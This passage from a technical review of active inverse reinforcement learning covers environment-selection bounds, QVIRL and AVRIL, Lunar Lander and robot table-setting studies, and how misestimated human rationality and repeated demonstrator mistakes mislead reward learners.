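for a single weight, and the same limit holds with many weights, up to a constant factor. By asking for a demonstration where the gain is highest, the learner works on the environment with the worst guarantee.

### A bound that ignores the number of environments

The true gains depend on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so it starts with a round-robin warm-up, using each environment in turn. Once its estimate of the weights is good enough to estimate the gains, it switches to the active rule.

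After the warm-up, the regret in every environment in the set is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n m}$$

ignoring logarithms. Here n is the number of rounds, m is the number of demonstrations per round, and d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that at least one environment can reveal. The factor d_⋆ equals d_U/β in deterministic environments and can be larger in random ones. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the bound, provided that the warm-up takes no more than half of the rounds and m isn't too large.

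The number of environments on offer doesn't appear in the bound because the gain can't stay high. Each time the learner uses an environment with a high gain, the ellipsoid loses a large share of its volume. The information in each direction grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds, which limits how much volume the ellipsoid can lose in total. The average gain after k rounds therefore can't be much more than d_U log(k)/k. Since the learner always picks the environment with the highest gain, no other environment can have a higher one.

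Round-robin has no such protection. If only one of 100 environments is informative, it spends 99% of the demonstrations on the others.

For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for any weights that matter there but that no available environment can reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, and neither does a better selection rule. The learner needs a more varied set of environments. (An expert who departs from the assumed model adds another error that doesn't shrink.)

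The active rule takes little extra computation because it reuses policies that the learner has already computed to estimate the reward. The regret-based rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues solves a planning problem for each environment under each reward estimate, so with 100 environments it solves about 5,000 problems in round 50.

### Ten random environments of four kinds

Villin and colleagues ran each of their main experiments 20 times, with one demonstration per round and an expert who behaved exactly as the learner assumed. They began with random decision problems that had 20 states and five actions, and each state-action pair had its own weight, so there were 100 weights to learn. They constructed sets of ten environments that differed in how well a reward learned in one carried over to the others.

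When the ten environments were equivalent, all the methods, including behaviour cloning, did about equally well. As the sets became more varied, the methods that used only one environment stopped improving.

When each environment differed from the others by a similar amount, the active learner used them about equally often, much like round-robin. Its advantage was largest on uneven sets, where some environments had a lot in common and others were isolated. On those sets, it concentrated on the most isolated environment and the five that had the most in common with the rest.

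After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The training environments were deterministic, but actions in the new ones had random effects. The table gives the regret in the worst of the 1,000, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
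| Chosen by regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active selection without a warm-up had 36% less regret than round-robin on the uneven sets but only 9% less on the even sets, where nearly all the improvement over a single environment came from using several environments.

The last two rows go against the usual argument for IRL. With demonstrations from one environment, a learned reward did worse in new environments than a copied policy. The reward contained errors that had no effect in the original environment but did in the new ones.

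### Why unsolvable mazes were informative

The 100 mazes were 7×7 grids with the same starting cell and three goals, where the agent earned a reward by waiting. About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal. On the full set, the active rule without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match round-robin with 100. It also beat round-robin and regret-based selection on sets of 5 and 20 mazes.

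The active learner often picked mazes that couldn't be solved. Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that such mazes "yield no information at all". Their rule avoids these mazes because a learner can't have much regret where no reward can be gained.

In an open maze with every goal walled off, the expert wanders, choosing all five actions equally often. The learner can infer from this that no reachable cell is better than the others. If waiting in one of them earned even 0.1, the expert, whose β was 20 in these experiments, would wait there at least seven times as often as it would take any other action. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and stays there, so the learner finds out much less about the rest of the grid.

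The expert behaves just as randomly in the jail as in the open maze. This behaviour is useless in the jail because every reward predicts it, but in the open maze it rules out most rewards because they predict something else.

This depends heavily on the model of the expert. A person who can't reach any goal might stop moving or search the walls for a way out, and the learner would treat either behavior as evidence about the reward. Villin and colleagues didn't test the method with people.

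### Why skipping the warm-up worked

According to the theory, the active rule is reliable only after the warm-up. In the experiments, the warm-up took a third of the demonstrations and made the results worse. On the unevenly varied sets, it raised the final regret by about 15% compared with no warm-up. Regret rose steadily as the warm-up got longer, and a learner that used round-robin throughout ended with about three times as much. In the mazes, the version with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up.

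The required warm-up is long because the proof covers the worst case. With the settings in these experiments, the formula gives a warm-up of more than ten million demonstrations. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to runs of 100 demonstrations, and the only evidence for the active rule at that scale is experimental.

The bound doesn't seem to explain the size of the savings either. It is better for active selection than for round-robin only when there are more environments than combinations of weights to learn. There were ten environments and up to 100 weights in the random problems, and 100 environments and up to 245 weights in the mazes.

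Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may make a separate warm-up unnecessary, because it starts with environments that provide information the learner doesn't yet have. The gain is a ratio, so it is very large in any direction where the learner knows almost nothing. If the learner has 0.01 units of information about lava and a board offers 0.3, the gain is 30. Early on, a rough estimate of the gains is enough to choose well. Even if a poor estimate of the weights makes the learner think the board offers only 0.1, the gain is still 10, far above that of a board that offers only information the learner already has.

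It still needs some demonstrations to base that idea on. Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the environments in advance, using curvatures computed as if every weight were zero. The best version of this did almost as well as choosing them one at a time on the random problems, but did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

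## From gridworlds to continuous control, driving and robots

Most tests of active IRL have used small grids, because a learner that samples rewards has to solve a planning problem for each sample. QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids this by learning a distribution over Q-values directly, which made active questions practical in Lunar Lander. There is less evidence from driving and robots. In the robot studies where the learner used a reward posterior to choose questions for people, they compared simulated motions rather than demonstrating the task.

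### A planning problem for every sampled reward

Policy entropy, expected information gain and ActiveVaR all depend on what the expert would do under each sampled reward. To predict this, the learner needs the optimal Q-values for that reward, which it usually gets by solving the whole planning problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo requires solving it for every proposed reward, including rejected ones, and the learner has to rerun the sampling after each answer.

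In 2009, Lopes and colleagues reported that full sampling on a grid with 100 states took about 12,000 rewards, each of which required solving a planning problem. Their local approximation first reached a single best-guess reward in about 50 steps and then sampled 20 rewards near it. This required solving about 70 planning problems, roughly 170 times fewer.

The larger figure probably exaggerates the difficulty of that task. If only the goal's cell was unknown, as in their 15×15 test, there were 100 possible rewards, and a program that stored its solutions would have had to solve only 100 problems. Storing solutions helps much less when there are many unknown numbers, because the sampler rarely returns to the same reward. The number of samples needed also grows. The bound that Lopes and colleagues take from Ramachandran and Amir rises roughly with the square of the number of unknowns if the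 rewards are small, so it is about 1,100 times higher for 100 separate cells than for three terrain types. For larger rewards, the bound grows exponentially.

Lopes and colleagues point out that the local approximation may represent the posterior badly if the posterior has several separate peaks. Suppose someone has shown a robot how to put a vase in the centre of a table, where there happened to be a cup. One peak corresponds to "in the centre" and another to "above the cup". A learner that samples only around the first peak predicts the same placement from every sample, even after the cup has moved. Because the samples agree, it has no reason to ask whether the vase should go in the centre or above the cup.

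In continuous tasks, the learner can't solve the planning problem exactly. For the puddle world, Lopes and colleagues drew 800 rewards and approximated the Q-values from a batch of 3,200 sampled moves. In harder tasks, solving each planning problem takes a complete run of reinforcement learning. If one run took ten minutes, 12,000 runs would take 83 days, and the learner would have to repeat them after the next answer. Asking about several states at once spreads this computation over several answers, but the learner then has to choose all the states before seeing any answers.

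### Learning the Q-values directly

Computing rewards from Q-values is much easier than the reverse, because the learner only has to rearrange the formula for Q*. Suppose that at the earlier fork, going straight has a Q-value of 8 and the best action from the mud cell has a Q-value of 10. The reward for entering the mud must then be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. The learner can therefore propose a set of Q-values and test them without planning. It uses the Boltzmann formula to check them against the expert's actions, and this subtraction to check the implied rewards against the prior.

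In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues built a sampler called ValueWalk on this idea. It is accurate but still uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which slows down badly as the number of unknowns grows. In QVIRL, they replace the sampling with a neural network. For each state and action, the network outputs an average Q-value, a standard deviation, and a short list of numbers that determines how strongly this Q-value correlates with others. These define a joint normal distribution over all the Q-values. Training makes the expert's actions likely under this distribution while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior.

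The learner needs the correlations to choose questions, because the expert's choice depends only on the gap between Q-values. Suppose the Q-values of going straight and going round each have a standard deviation of 2. If they are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the learner has a lot to find out. If their correlation is 0.95, the gap's standard deviation is only about 0.6. A network that produced the two standard deviations but no correlation couldn't distinguish these cases.

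AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, is also fast but keeps only a single Q-function alongside its distribution over rewards. That Q-function gives only one set of action probabilities in each state, so if the learner used it to score questions, the expected information gain would be zero everywhere. To test AVRIL with active questions, Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from its posterior and solve a planning problem for each, which brought back the computation that AVRIL was meant to avoid.

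### Overconfident learners and poor questions

Bajgar and colleagues first compared the three methods without active questions, on 100 random 8×8 grids with five short demonstrations each. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals that contained the true reward | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| 90% intervals that contained the expert's action probability | 91% | 91% | 73% |
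| Return of the apprentice policy (0 is random, 100 is optimal) | 75 | 71 | −22 |

They then had each method use Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 starting cells, and the expert took five steps from each. As mentioned earlier, QVIRL nearly matched accurate sampling in this test, while AVRIL stalled after ten queries.

The narrow intervals help to explain the stall. At the fork where two rewards favour opposite paths, a learner that considers the rewards equally likely expects 0.47 bits of information from one answer, while a learner that is wrongly 98% sure of one reward expects only 0.04 bits. The second learner will ask somewhere else, even though it may have the wrong path.

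But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of bad questions from the effect of using the answers badly. AVRIL's apprentice did worse than a random policy even when nobody was choosing questions, so it might have failed to improve with good questions too. Giving AVRIL the questions that QVIRL had chosen would have helped settle this, but Bajgar and colleagues don't report such a test.

AVRIL is also hard to tune. One setting controls how closely the rewards must agree with the Q-function. On a 3×3 grid, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the uncertainty to almost nothing in eight of the nine cells, and lowering it to 0.1 returned the posterior almost to the prior. Both extremes are bad for active learning. A learner with no uncertainty sees no value in any question. If the posterior barely responds to evidence, the scores barely change after an answer, so the learner may ask the same question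 again. For the comparison on 8×8 grids, Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL an advantage by choosing the setting that best matched ValueWalk on separate grids.

Good 90% intervals don't guarantee good estimates of rare, large losses, which matter most for ActiveVaR. Bajgar and colleagues also trained cautious policies that maximise the average return over the worst 10% of possible rewards. Under ValueWalk's posterior, QVIRL's cautious policy scored 50 on this measure, compared with 62 for ValueWalk's. QVIRL's ordinary policy scored 49, so cautious training improved its score by only about one point.

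One likely reason is that QVIRL treats every reward as normally distributed. In the 3×3 example, many of the true distributions had a longer tail on the negative side, which a normal distribution can't reproduce. On the 8×8 grids, Bajgar and colleagues tested active questions only with Reward-EIG, so we don't know how much this flaw would affect ActiveVaR's choices.

### Active questions in Lunar Lander

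In Lunar Lander, eight numbers describe the spacecraft's state, including its position, speed and angle, and the agent has four actions. Trinh and colleagues studied this task in 2022 using randomly chosen demonstrations. They left active questions in continuous tasks to future work and named the repeated sampling as a limitation of their experiments.

QVIRL made the active version feasible, and Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both clearly beat random choice in the test described earlier. Accurate sampling is impractical in this task, so nobody knows how close the questions they chose were to the best available.

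The conditions were favourable. The expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and it picked its actions by the Boltzmann formula with β = 3, a value the learner knew. Bajgar and colleagues had to modify the simulator so that a flight could start from any chosen state. Lunar Lander is also fairly easy to learn from ordinary demonstrations. With 15 complete flights, even behaviour cloning reached the expert's level, so choosing questions carefully is useful only when flights are scarce.

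Training took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core. If the learner retrained from scratch after each of 30 answers, the expert would wait between one and seven and a half hours in total. That doesn't matter with a simulated expert, but a person would need a learner that updates its existing network quickly. The wait would be even longer for tasks with camera images. On a graphics processor, QVIRL took about 90 minutes to learn to play Pong from raw pixels and seven hours to learn Space Invaders. Bajgar and colleagues didn't try active questions on either game.

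### Driving on a simulated highway

In 2018, Brown and colleagues used a simulated highway where the learner sampled states at random and picked those with the highest Value-at-Risk. As mentioned in the first section, its questions shifted toward rarer situations, which is how a sensible learner should behave. But Brown and colleagues did not measure whether the answers improved the learner's driving.

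*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* went further in 2023 by having people answer its two-action questions in a driving simulator. Its main comparisons, which measured task performance against the number of questions asked, used a simulated expert. The study also ran the algorithm on a real robot arm in a reaching task, to show that this was possible.

### Placing a vase and a spoon

Brown and colleagues also taught a robot two table-setting preferences. The first was to place a vase in the centre of the table but not on top of any of the four objects already there. The second was to place a spoon in a bowl surrounded by six irrelevant objects. The reward for a location was a weighted sum of terms that shrank with distance from each object and from nine fixed points on the table, and the learner had to find the weights.

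Each query was a new layout of the table, and the expert showed where the item should go. The learner chose its query like this:

1. Generate 50 random layouts by moving one object at a time.
2. For each layout, find the best location under the most probable reward.
3. Find the best location under every reward sampled from the posterior, and measure how far each is from the first.
4. Ask about the layout where the 0.95 quantile of these distances is largest.

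Suppose the learner has seen the vase go in the centre, where there was a cup, and isn't sure whether the centre or the cup mattered. If a new layout moves only a fork, both explanations predict the same location, so the distance between the predictions is zero. If the cup moves 30 centimetres, the predictions are 30 centimetres apart. The learner asks about the layout with the cup moved if the less likely explanation has more than a 5% probability.

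Distance also lets users set a stopping threshold they understand. A user who can't say what a regret of 0.3 means can still ask for the vase to be within two centimetres of the right place, and the learner can stop when its bound on the distance falls below that.

Across 100 trials, the active questions led to smaller placement errors on 200 random test layouts than random questions did, for both the vase and the spoon. The learner's bound stayed above its actual worst error and tightened with more demonstrations.

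Brown and colleagues generated the demonstrations from a reward they had written themselves instead of asking a person, so they didn't have to rearrange a real table for every query. They used the robot only at the end, to place the items according to the learned rewards. The task also avoids the planning problem that makes other robot tasks slow, because placing a vase is one decision and the program can find the best location by moving uphill on the reward from several random starting points. The result is good evidence that ActiveVaR can choose useful layouts, but it doesn't show that the method would work for a long sequence of movements.

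### Robot studies in which people answered

More recent robot studies have had other people answer the questions. Tung, Kumar and colleagues, in *CRED* (2026), and Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), asked people which of two simulated motions they preferred. Both studies chose their questions by expected information gain about the reward. Five months before *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues asked people for demonstrations on a real arm, in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) and *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) also asked people for demonstrations, but neither used a reward posterior.

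| Study | Task | Who answered | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues | Carrying coffee over a cluttered table; choosing a delivery route | 25 people, with six comparisons per task | Correlation between learned and true rewards, workload, ease of answering |
| Merker and colleagues, October 2026 | Carrying coffee near a laptop and a person, in simulation | 12 people, with ten comparisons per task | True reward of the motions the learner ranked highest, workload |
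| Merker and colleagues, May 2026 | Carrying a mug near a laptop and a person, with a real arm | 12 people, with three demonstrations per task | Change in the same score, workload |
| *Give Me an Example Like This* | Three simulated navigation tasks | Human experts, giving whole demonstrations | Speed of learning, perceived workload, time spent |
| *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* | Robot tasks, including pushing with an obstacle | 26 people, giving demonstrations | Success of a robot trained on demonstrations that people later chose unaided for a new task |

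Tung and colleagues tested a method that samples rewards from the posterior, keeps a varied selection, and plans the best motion for each. It then scores every pair of motions by expected information gain, and searches for the table layout or road surface that gives the most informative pair. Planning again takes a lot of computation, because the program has to plan for every selected reward in every environment it considers, which Tung and colleagues name as a limitation.

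The resulting questions worked well. In the table task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 when the learner chose from random motions in random layouts. For delivery routes, the figures were 0.78 and 0.57. Both methods used information gain, so the improvement came from having better pairs to choose from. (The difference was statistically significant for the routes but not for the table.)

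In simulation, the random routes had been the only alternative that did not fall behind. Tung and colleagues found that people had trouble interpreting these routes, which didn't have to reach the destination. The usual score is calculated as if people could judge confusing pairs as reliably as clear ones, so it is too high for questions like these.

Merker and colleagues studied a posterior that starts out wrong. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may focus on keeping the mug upright and ignore how close it passes to people. The learner then misestimates how much that distance matters and has to use its first questions to correct the error. Their solution keeps the posterior for the features the demonstrations covered well, flattens it for the neglected ones, and concentrates it near zero for irrelevant objects. Information gain then leads the learner to ask about the neglected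 features without any change to the acquisition function.

With simulated people, this correction improved the score by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. It also helped the 12 participants significantly, as did telling them which feature the robot was unsure about. The two together helped more than either alone. But the experimenters gave the learner the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to guess. They also used information gain to choose questions in all four versions of the study, so the results don't show whether this works better than choosing questions at random when people answer.

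The study with the real arm tested how to ask for a demonstration, since the experimenters had fixed the uncertain feature in advance. When the robot named that feature, people's demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when people gave extra demonstrations without any guidance, and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot perform the task. These effects are small, but they suggest that more demonstrations don't help much if people keep neglecting the same feature.

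Participants rated comparisons as much less physically demanding than guiding the arm by hand, at 3.8 against 31.7 on average. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant, and the ratings came from two separate groups of 12 people.

In all three 2026 studies, the researchers told participants what the robot should do, such as avoid electronics or stay close to the table. This gave the researchers a true reward to score the results against. It also means the studies measured how well people could communicate a goal they had been given, whereas people's own preferences may be vaguer.

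In *Give Me an Example Like This*, the learner requested demonstrations with particular features, based on uncertainty about its own policy. The paper reports faster learning than its baselines, a lower perceived workload, and less time required from demonstrators. None of these five studies had people demonstrate a task on a physical robot from situations selected using a reward posterior.

Physical robots also limit which queries a learner can safely use. Merker and colleagues showed their comparisons in simulation because running arbitrary motions on a real arm is unsafe. A safety filter would block dangerous motions, but the learner would then get no examples of behaviour that people reject, and it would tend to overestimate the reward of the blocked motions.

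## What happens when the demonstrator answers inconsistently

The guarantees and efficiency gains described so far depend on a model of how the expert makes mistakes. If the expert makes more random mistakes than the model predicts, the learner still moves towards the right reward but becomes confident too soon. If the expert makes the same mistake every time, the learner becomes confident in a wrong reward, and asking again increases that confidence. Active questions increase both risks because they tend to put the expert in states that are unfamiliar or where the options are almost equally good.

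### Five assumptions in one formula

When the learner multiplies Boltzmann probabilities to update its reward posterior, it makes five assumptions about the expert.

| Assumption | What it gives the learner | How a person might break it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert has one fixed reward | Old answers stay valid, so the learner can combine them all | Someone becomes more careful about lava after seeing an accident |
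| Mistakes depend only on the Q-values | A mistake is evidence that two actions are close in value | Someone presses the wrong key or misjudges the robot's momentum |
| β is known and the same everywhere | Each answer has a known strength as evidence | Someone gets tired, or finds demonstrations harder than comparisons |
| Answers are independent, given the reward | Repeated answers add up | Someone misreads a state and gives the same wrong answer each time |
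| The expert is equally competent in every state | The learner can ask about any state without checking whether the expert can answer | Someone has never driven on ice |

Bajgar and colleagues (2025) state the third assumption and note that it is common in the field. The fifth assumption matters most for active learning, because the learner chooses which states the expert has to deal with.

### Random mistakes make the learner overconfident

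Suppose two rewards are equally likely and favour opposite actions in some state. The learner assumes that the expert answers correctly 95% of the time, so each answer multiplies the odds for the reward it supports by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the expert then gives the opposite answer, the odds return to even.

If the demonstrator is right only 75% of the time and errs at random, each answer should multiply the odds in favor of the action it supports by 3. The evidence still favors the right action on average, because most answers are correct. But when one action is ahead by two answers, a learner that assumes 95% accuracy puts the odds in favor of that action at 361 to 1, when they should be 9 to 1.

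Brown and colleagues' stopping rule calculates risk from these odds, so it stops too early if the odds are too high. The table shows results for a simpler learner that stops once it is 99% sure of one reward.

| Accuracy the learner assumes | Person's real accuracy | Average number of questions | Chance of choosing the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| 95% | 75% | 3.2 | 10% |
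| 75% | 75% | 9.9 | 0.4% |
| 75% | 95% | 5.6 | Below 0.0001% |

Underestimating a reliable person adds about three questions. Overestimating an unreliable one raises the chance of a wrong result from 0.4% to 10%.

The earlier tests of Brown and Niekum's regret bound fit this pattern, since the bound was often too low when the learner assumed too high a value of β.

### The same mistake every time

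Suppose the person always gives the same wrong answer in one state, perhaps because left and right look reversed from where they are standing. After three questions there, the learner's odds are 19³, or 6,859 to 1, in favour of the wrong reward. It would take three correct answers from other states to bring the odds back to even.

A learner that uses expected information gain is unlikely to keep asking questions that separate the two rewards. The expected gain from another such question falls from 0.71 bits at the start to 0.17 after one answer and 0.01 after two, so the learner moves on to other questions, and the criterion gives no reason to return to these.

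A person's answers can also be consistent with one another and still mislead the learner. At the fork in the gridworld, suppose the penalty for mud is 3, and the person never chooses by mistake but is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. The learner offers detours of two, three and four ordinary cells. The person takes the shortest detour and walks through the mud the other two times. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the penalty is between 1.09 and 1.98. Any value in that range explains all three choices, so the choices give no evidence that the assumed discount factor is wrong.

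Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found a shared error of this kind in ten people who played a version of Lunar Lander with a movable landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A learner that assumed the pilots were competent would probably infer from these flights that the pad was closer to the middle than it was.

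Later evidence from robots supports this. In the May 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, extra demonstrations without guidance slightly lowered the quality of the learned reward. Someone who overlooks how close a mug passes to a laptop will probably overlook it again in the next demonstration.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person is exact, and Hong and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers.

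In this example, the person picks a single number between 0 and 1, and the learner must infer one unknown weight. The person follows the Boltzmann formula, except that if the weight is below 0.001, they become a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny window around one particular value. If the window is narrow enough, this hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But if the only demonstration falls inside the window, it is strong evidence for a weight near zero, and the learner interprets it as an ordinary Boltzmann choice.

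This is a contrived person, whose oddity lies exactly where the data happen to be. For better-behaved people, Hong and colleagues proved a limit on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here θ* is the true set of reward weights and θ̃ is the learner's estimate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the person's action probabilities π* are from the model's probabilities π̃. The constant c is larger when an action's probability responds more sharply to the weights. The main condition is roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as a weight increases, it can't become attractive again as the weight increases further. Many natural biases meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates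 it.

If the learner assumes the person is right 95% of the time, the divergence is 0.23 when the person is actually right 75% of the time, and 3.0 in a state where the person is always wrong. The formula bounds the squared error in the weights, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error itself.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with simulated biases and with the ten people's flights. They trained one policy to imitate all the flights together, treated it as the true human, and gave the learner a series of models between a near-optimal pilot and this imitation. The error in the reward fell as the model got closer to the imitation. This is encouraging, but pooling ten people hides the differences between them, and real improvements to a model don't necessarily move it directly towards how people behave.

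### Why active questions find people's weak spots

The average on the right side of that formula is over the states the person normally visits. An active learner chooses which states to ask about, so the guarantee doesn't cover the data it collects. Suppose the model is accurate except in unusual states, which make up 2% of ordinary behaviour and where the divergence is 0.5. The average divergence is then 0.01. If the learner asks half of its questions in those unusual states, the average over its data is 0.25, which is 25 times as high.

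Inconsistent answers are a realistic worry, because one of the main reasons to ask questions is to find unusual states, and the demonstrator has had the least practice in those states.

Decisions between nearly equal options cause a separate problem, because a small bias can reverse which option the person usually chooses. Suppose someone has a slight habit of turning right, which acts like a bonus of 0.5 for that action, and β is 2. At a junction where left is better by 2, the person goes left 95% of the time, close to the 98% that the model predicts. At a junction where left is better by only 0.25, the person goes left 38% of the time, while the model predicts 62%. If the learner doesn't know which path is better there, the answers will on average lead it to the wrong conclusion.

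A learner that already knows the right action at the first junction will ask at the second, whether it uses expected myopic gain or PAC-EIG. The mistake at the second junction loses little return there, but it matters more if the learner uses the answer to estimate a penalty that also affects larger decisions elsewhere.

### How people answer a robot's questions

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 18 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Each person demonstrated each skill twice by guiding the robot's arm. The robot then asked two scripted questions about that skill.

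| What the robot did | Average time to answer | People who ranked it easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Performed a motion and asked if it was right | 3.3 seconds | 10 |
| Asked for a demonstration from a chosen start | 24.1 seconds | 3 |
| Asked whether some feature mattered, such as the bottle's angle | 7.2 seconds | 5 |

The differences in ease were not statistically significant, and each kind of question was paired with a different skill, which makes the kinds harder to compare. Some participants didn't understand the questions about features, so the experimenter had to repeat those questions. Excluding those cases, answers took 4.1 seconds on average.

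The more worrying result is that some answers that sounded clear held only under certain conditions. Nearly everyone answered the yes-or-no questions with a plain yes or no. But one person wrote that the right answer to the question about pouring heights depended on the situation. Another, who had said yes to a way of pouring cereal, wrote afterwards that it would work only with a full box. A learner that recorded a plain yes would apply it to half-empty boxes too. No value of β describes this error, because it comes from a condition that the question left out.

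In one scripted motion, the robot poured the cereal from a direction that none of the participants' demonstrations came near. Cakmak and Thomaz think the arm was hard to guide there. People could still watch the motion and judge it, which suggests that in unusual states a learner may do better asking for a judgement than a demonstration. However, the study didn't measure how often the answers were correct.

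People may also decline to answer. In earlier experiments by Cakmak and Thomaz, teachers sometimes ignored the robot's questions, particularly those they considered bad. Even when people answer, a question that is informative in theory may confuse them, as the random routes did in the study by Tung and colleagues.

### Assuming a less reliable expert

The simplest remedy is to lower β, which makes each answer count for less. Cohn and colleagues suggested this in 2011 for answers that are noisy or that no candidate reward fully explains. In their driving test they set β to 40, which they described as fairly high confidence. At that setting, an expert choosing between two actions whose values differ by only 0.1 picks the better one 98% of the time. They didn't test other settings of β, and their expert was a computer program.

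Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did make the comparison, in simulated gridworlds. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, as in the table of stopping errors above. They advise erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

However, part of their theoretical case for this is too strong. They state that if the person is faultless, the true reward is always among those that best fit the answers, whatever β the learner assumes, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. At the fork, a faultless expert always walks through the mud if the true penalty is 1.9. With β = 2, the learner gives each such choice a probability of 54% under that penalty and 98% under a penalty of 0.1, so 0.1 fits better. The learner mistakes the expert's reliability for a strong preference.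 It still chooses the right path at this fork, but it might choose wrongly on a board with a shorter detour.

A lower β also can't correct a repeated error. If the learner assumes 75% accuracy, three identical wrong answers give odds of 27 to 1 for the wrong reward, and ten give 59,049 to 1.

### Measuring reliability first

A better remedy is to estimate β from the person's answers. Ghosal and colleagues did this with a calibration stage in which the person pursued a reward that the learner already knew. They used four such rewards and asked for feedback five times on each. When the simulated person was unreliable, the fitted β led to much lower regret than a default of 1 and did nearly as well as the true β.

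Twenty simple answers give only a rough estimate of β. If two options are known to differ in reward by 1 and the person picks the better one 15 times out of 20, the best estimate of β is 1.10, but the 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. A demonstration contains several choices, so twenty demonstrations would narrow the range considerably.

Fitting β also reduced regret for some simulated people whose mistakes were systematic, including those who were short-sighted and those who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. When this optimism was extreme, all the rewards explained the person's behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β could identify the right reward.

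For an active learner, β affects which question to ask as well as how to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information when people were reliable, while comparisons gave more when they weren't. An unreliable person free to choose any action will often choose an uninformative one, whereas a comparison can restrict the choice to two informative options. In a simulation where people were far more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations, choosing questions with the right β made a large difference.

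In a small study, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β improved learning from demonstrations, especially when the learner could choose between asking for demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The best β for the same person can therefore differ greatly between kinds of question, at least when one kind is made hard on purpose.

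### Learning β and the reward together

Calibration requires people to pursue a goal that isn't theirs, which they may do more or less carefully than their own. Ghosal and colleagues mention treating both β and the reward as unknown instead, but they didn't test this.

The method can work well when mistakes are random. Suppose the learner thinks the person is equally likely to be 95% or 75% accurate. If two answers agree, the odds that they are correct are about 23 to 1, compared with 361 to 1 for a learner that is certain the person is 95% accurate. If they disagree, the probability that the person is only 75% accurate rises from 50% to 80%, and the learner becomes more cautious.

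When the person repeats a mistake, the learner wrongly raises its estimate of their accuracy, because it treats consistent answers as evidence of competence. Three identical wrong answers raise the estimated probability that the person is 95% accurate from 50% to 66%.

The learner also has trouble inferring the scale of the reward, because a careful person with mild preferences behaves exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. It can tell them apart only if it knows the size of some reward in advance, such as the value of the goal in the gridworld.

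To guard against repeated mistakes, the learner must model them. Suppose it assumes 95% accuracy but allows a 10% chance that the person has a fixed habit in this state, equally likely to favour either action. Two identical answers then raise the odds in favour of the chosen action to about 16 to 1, and further repeats don't raise them. This gives the learner a reason to test the same preference in a different state, where the habit may not apply.

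### Easier questions and richer models

A learner can also try to avoid bad answers by asking better questions. The method in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) favours informative questions that are easy to answer, offers "About Equal" as a third choice, and tries to stop at the right time. The third choice is useful in states where the options are finely balanced. Without it, a person who sees no difference has to pick at random, and the learner needs many answers to recognise that the choices are random.

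Expected information gain already favours easy questions somewhat, because it subtracts the randomness the model predicts in the demonstrator's answers. But the model predicts this randomness only from the gap between the Q-values. It doesn't account for confusing videos or unfamiliar states, so the learner needs separate evidence about what people find hard.

The wording of a question can also help. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites a 2009 study by Rosenthal and colleagues on whether people answer a robot more accurately when it adds context or says how uncertain it is. If the robot had mentioned how full the cereal box was, it would have avoided the misleading yes described above.

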